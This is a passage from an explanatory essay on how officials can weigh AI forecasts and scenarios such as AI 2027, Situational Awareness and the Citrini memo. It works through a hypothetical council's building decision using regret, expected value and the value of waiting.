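Even people who expect fast progress can underestimate AI. Epoch AI says the people it surveyed probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. Yet their median forecast for Cybench, a test of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, and AI reached 82%. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that doesn't fully explain their low forecasts. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold, from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

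Other collections of forecasts suggest the opposite. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the checkable predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI's progress. Much of the difference comes from which forecasts are in the sample. Someone who expects AI to replace accountants in 2050 has made no prediction that can fail in 2025, so a list of predictions that have come due will contain too many from people who expect fast change. Epoch AI's survey avoided this by asking everyone the same question about the same date.

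The forecasters in that survey also overestimated how much public opinion would change, so their errors on revenue and test scores don't justify moving every date earlier in a story about schools.

Graders can also judge a scenario too early. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus declared that AGI was not coming in 2027 or during Trump's second term, after Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. But a change in an author's forecast is not an event, and neither deadline had passed. By November 2026, AI 2027's authors again thought AGI before 2028 was quite possible. That doesn't prove Marcus wrong either, and both forecasts still have to be checked against events.

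The same problem affects grades for *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, enormous spending on computing power and an AI race between the United States and China. In March 2026 one reader had Claude check its main claims. It was still months too early to judge the forecast that seemed to be the clearest miss, which was that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The most generous estimate at the time of the check was $60 billion, and a commenter said that being wrong by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad.

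Another scorecard, from the essay's second anniversary, covered eight predictions. The grader rated three as on track, including the growth in spending, and two as open, including AGI by 2027. Two more were too early to grade, and one was wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. Instead, Chinese companies had released models that the grader put only three to six months behind the best.

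A commenter disagreed, arguing that open models were still well behind and that investors clearly believed secrecy was worth paying for. The dispute is partly about wording, since open models may not have faded but could still be too weak to matter in an arms race. The grader had prepared for such arguments by stating that the verdict would go back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

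## Using scenarios in decisions

The insurance city has to sign a building contract for its new office district years before anyone can grade a scenario about its insurers. Suppose the council can build the whole district (policy A) or build a third of it in a form that could later become flats (policy B). The table gives invented figures for the net benefit to the city in three possible futures, in tens of millions of dollars.

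| | Insurers keep their staff | Jobs go slowly | Jobs go fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: build it all** | 10 | 4 | −8 |
| **B: build a third** | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Councillors will choose A if they have read only a story in which the insurers keep their staff, because 10 is more than 6, and B if they have read only one about fast job losses. Their arithmetic is right in both cases, but whoever picked the story has in effect made the decision.

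### Rules for several futures

Councillors who take all three futures seriously need a rule for combining them. One rule uses *regret*, which is how much less a policy yields in a given future than the best available policy would have. If the insurers keep their staff, the regret from B is 4 (10 − 6). If the jobs go slowly, the regret from A is 1. If they go fast, it is 9, because the city loses 8 when it could have gained 1. The largest regret is 9 for A and 4 for B, so a council that wants to minimise its largest regret chooses B and builds a third.

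Another rule uses *expected value*. The council multiplies each result by the probability of that future and adds up the products. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the whole district is better:

A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × (−8) = 6.4

B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.2

With probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, A yields 2.2 and B yields 4.1, so the council should build a third.

| Rule | What the council has to know | Choice |
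|---|---|---|
| Plan for one future | The results in that future | A if the insurers keep their staff, otherwise B |
| Minimise the largest regret | The results of every option in every future | B |
| Maximise expected value | The same, and the probability of each future | A at 60/30/10, B at 30/40/30 |

The choice that minimises regret depends on which futures and options are listed, and deciding which futures to list can reopen the argument about probabilities. If someone removes fast job losses as too far-fetched, the largest regret from A drops to 1 and the council should build everything. Adding an option can also reverse the choice, even if the council rejects that option. Suppose a developer proposes a district twice as large, which would yield 16, 0 and −10. Its largest regret is 11, so the council rejects it. However, the best possible result if the insurers keep their staff is now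 16, which raises the largest regret from B to 10. The largest regret from A is still 9, so the council switches from B to A.

Expected value doesn't have this problem, but it requires people to roughly agree on probabilities. Agreeing is easier if they work out the probability at which the better choice changes. If the chance of slow job losses stays at 30%, A is better as long as the chance of fast job losses is below about 19%. The mayor and the treasurer can then disagree about whether that chance is 2% or 12% and still choose the same contract. The council should also check whether the city could survive the worst result. If a loss of $80 million would bankrupt the city, −8 understates the harm.

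The Government Office for Science gave its five scenarios no likelihoods, and argues that collecting data or calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. It suggests using the scenarios to stress-test policies, prepare contingency plans and watch for early warnings, and wants each policy team to ask what each scenario would mean for its own area. A department can do all of this without probabilities, and can also look for the policy it would regret least. But if it spends a fixed budget on one policy instead of another, it is acting as if some futures were likely enough to justify the cost. It can make that assumption explicit by working out at what likelihoods its choice would change.

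### Experiments on scenario planning

Very few experiments have tested whether scenarios improve decisions. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported four, two on the ranges people give for uncertain quantities and two on whether their beliefs were logically coherent. People usually make such ranges too narrow, and working with several scenarios tended to widen them. Schoemaker thought scenarios could make people less overconfident in their forecasts by drawing on another bias, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than it is. Wider ranges help only people who were overconfident to begin with.

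In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. For example, a plan that "saves 400 of 1,000 jobs" sounds better than one that "loses 600 of 1,000". Scenario planning also improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional planning tools did. These were classroom decisions whose outcomes could not be followed for years, so the study measured only how well the students decided.

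The best evidence on working professionals comes from three field experiments by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. The researchers found only three earlier experiments, all on students. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (2016), by three of the same researchers, describes the design. The participants worked on transport infrastructure, most of which lasts for decades, and their companies and agencies planned to use the four scenarios in their own work. Two to six days before the workshop, each participant judged whether to invest in particular pieces of infrastructure. The participants judged again after using the scenarios, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers.

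The participants' confidence did not change overall, but their choices often did. They became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and less favourable if it wasn't. According to the summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, they also tended to move towards more flexible options. In the insurance city, a councillor who spends a morning on the scenario with fast job losses will probably become less favourable to the full office district, whether or not that scenario is likely.

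Another experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game that players could win only by abandoning a strategy that had worked before. Imagining several futures helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had been doing.

There is little evidence, and none of it is about AI. It suggests that scenarios can change people's minds and make them less attached to old plans, but it doesn't show that the new plans turn out better. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100% after a scenario exercise, which is a reason for caution. The field experiments give officials a practical reason to read a second scenario before deciding, since a single one can move their judgement in whichever direction it points.

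### How readers took *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* reached far more people than any of these experiments, but nobody recorded what its readers believed beforehand. The fullest account of its reception comes from Lifland, who co-wrote it. He told AXRP that it got about as much attention as his 90th-percentile expectation, meaning he had given it only a one in ten chance of getting more. The reactions were mostly positive, including some from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading.

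The title helped draw more attention to the date than the team had anticipated. According to Lifland, some readers focused on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. He still thought many people had changed their minds in the right direction, because they now took seriously that AGI could come soon. But someone choosing a career or planning a school building can make opposite decisions depending on whether they think AGI could come by 2027 or will come in 2027.

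The team wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single one would make it look too confident. But the two endings share the same events up to late 2027, so adding the second couldn't convey any uncertainty the team had about the date.

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the response. The entries were less exciting than the team had hoped, and few people produced high-quality work that built on the original. One reason may be that it is harder to make a small contribution to a story than to a forecasting model, in which a critic can change a single number. Lifland suggests picking one part of the scenario and explaining what would happen instead.

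Hanson defends single scenarios on the grounds that each author can explore one future while others cover the rest. The shortage of other detailed scenarios weakens this argument. An official who found *AI 2027* persuasive had few equally detailed alternatives to compare it with.

### The Citrini memo

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a 7,000-word memo written as if in June 2028. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* identifies the authors as James van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor.

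*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the memo's plot. AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Former high earners stop spending and default on their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%. The memo's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction", written in the hope that readers will be better prepared for tail risks (unlikely but very bad outcomes).

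On Monday the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 800 points. Barchart, a market data company, reported falls of more than 8% for Capital One, 7% for American Express, 6% for DoorDash and 5% for Mastercard, and linked the losses in payment and delivery shares to the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

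Investors also had other reasons to sell. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traces a series of falls in technology shares back to 30 January, when Anthropic released add-ons for office work. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman also points to the Supreme Court's ruling against Donald Trump's tariffs, the new tariffs that followed and fears of an attack on Iran. He therefore writes only that the memo "may have played a role" in the fall of the Dow.

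The evidence is stronger for individual companies. The economics blogger Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that many of the shares that fell belonged to companies the memo had named. IBM's shares fell after real news, Anthropic's announcement that its AI could handle the old programming language COBOL. But the memo contained no new facts, and Smith thinks analysts who follow Mastercard had probably already thought about AI. He thinks frightened traders sold the same shares because the memo named them.

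A rough calculation shows how large the reaction was. Suppose American Express would lose 80% of its value if the memo came true. An investor who raised the probability of that from 2% to 5% should value the shares about 2.4% lower (0.03 × 80%). Justifying a 7% fall would take a rise of about 9 percentage points, which is a lot for an essay without new evidence. By Tuesday the market was recovering. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic had helped by announcing partnerships, which suggested that its AI would work with existing businesses instead of replacing them.

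### Was the memo's reasoning sound?

Many economists thought the memo was wrong to infer a collapsing economy from lost jobs. Krugman accepts that AI could destroy whole industries quickly, as streaming did to video rental shops. But if AI makes companies much more productive, prices fall, and people who keep their incomes can buy more. Total spending would shrink only if the losers had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, for example because the losers were deep in debt, and Krugman sees no evidence of that. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, similarly argued that the profits from AI don't vanish, because the people who receive them invest them, spend them or pay tax on them.

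Citadel also objected to the speed of the change, arguing that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now. The extra demand would push up the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people wherever AI cost more than workers. A scenario can reasonably include this limit, but its strength depends on how quickly computing becomes cheaper. Citadel's evidence on jobs is weaker. It cited an 11% rise in job advertisements for software engineers in early 2026, from which we can infer little about 2028 or about beginners' chances.

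Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, a rival story written in reply to the Citrini memo, criticises the memo's treatment of institutions. In the memo, AI improves rapidly, but governments do nothing as their tax income shrinks. Salman Ahmed of the investment company Fidelity International made the same objection, telling Claims Journal that politicians would respond to rising unemployment. The UK government's scenarios also leave out government action, but deliberately, so that officials can add their own. A reader of the Citrini memo could likewise add a tax on AI profits or an emergency payment to households in 2027 and check how much of the crisis remains.

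Citrini offered the memo as a tail risk, so calling it unlikely doesn't refute it. The serious objection is that the crisis couldn't happen even if AI replaced workers as fast as the memo describes. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, came close to this when he told reporters that the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics". Smith was more careful. He complained that Citrini used no explicit economic model, which makes its assumptions hard to check. But he could think of two vaguely plausible ways for an AI boom to cause a crash, neither of which he thought very likely.

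These objections don't apply to a slower version of the story. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Something similar could happen with AI without any crash in demand. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of economists signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI could put many people out of work. So an official would have been wrong to dismiss the risk to jobs in February on the grounds that economists had laughed at Citrini's crash.

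The betting exchange Kalshi turned the memo into a bet with checkable conditions. Its "Citrini scenario" comes true if at least three of five things happen before July 2028: unemployment exceeds 10%, the S&P 500 falls by more than 30%, house prices fall by more than 10% in a year in any of six big cities, consumer prices fall over a year, or workers' share of national income drops below 50%. Traders first put the chance at about 10%, and within weeks at over 30%.

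The 30% figure covers a crisis from any cause, so it isn't the chance that Citrini was right. None of the five conditions mentions AI, and the financial crisis of 2008–09 would have met three of them, because shares, house prices and consumer prices all fell. A pension fund that fears any deep recession can use the figure as it stands, but the chance of a crisis caused by AI must be lower.

### What to do with a single scenario

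An official who receives one scenario should start with the decision it might affect. If no plausible change in the story would alter what the official does, the official need not argue about its dates. The economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner linked their scenarios to decisions in a working paper described by Harvard's graduate school, GSAS. They outlined several scenarios for AI's effect on the American economy, looked at who would win and lose, and then asked what governments could do about it through taxes and spending.

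These questions are worth putting to the authors, or to the text if they don't answer:

- Is this a prediction, an exploration or a recommendation?
- How likely do you think the main outcome is, and what is your median date for it?
- Which event would change my decision, and what does it depend on?
- What do governments, unions and customers do in response?
- Do you gain anything if I believe this?

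The official should then find or write a second story, even one only a page long, in which the crucial event doesn't happen. Some colleagues can read one story first, and some the other. After that, the official should put the options and futures into a table like the council's, with rough numbers.

The results should fit on one page. The council's might look like this:

| What to write down | The council's entry |
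|---|---|
| Decision | Build all of the district or a third; the builder wants an answer by March 2027 but will wait a year for a fee |
| Crucial claim | The insurers will need far fewer desks by 2032 |
| Its probability | 5% before reading the scenario, 10% after, because two insurers have stopped hiring trainees |
| Where the choice changes | About 19% |
| Event to watch | The largest insurer gives up two floors by February 2028 |
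| Next review | March 2028, or as soon as the event happens |

The official should look again before taking a step that would be hard to undo, or when the chosen event happens. A frightening article is a poor reason to do so unless it contains new facts. When a scenario's forecast is revised, the official should ask what evidence led to the revision and whether it affects the crucial claim.

The council can also work out what waiting is worth. Suppose the largest insurer has a 10% chance of giving up the two floors if the insurers are going to keep their staff, 30% if they will cut jobs slowly and 60% if they will cut them fast. If the council starts with probabilities of 60/30/10 for these three scenarios and the insurer gives up the floors, the probabilities become about 29/43/29, and the council should build only a third. If the insurer keeps the floors, fast job losses become less likely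 and the council should build everything.

The chance of the event is 21%. Waiting a year and then choosing yields an average of about 6.8 over both cases, compared with 6.4 for signing the full contract now. The difference before rounding is 0.39, or $3.9 million. The council should wait if the builder's fee and the other costs of a year's delay total less than that.
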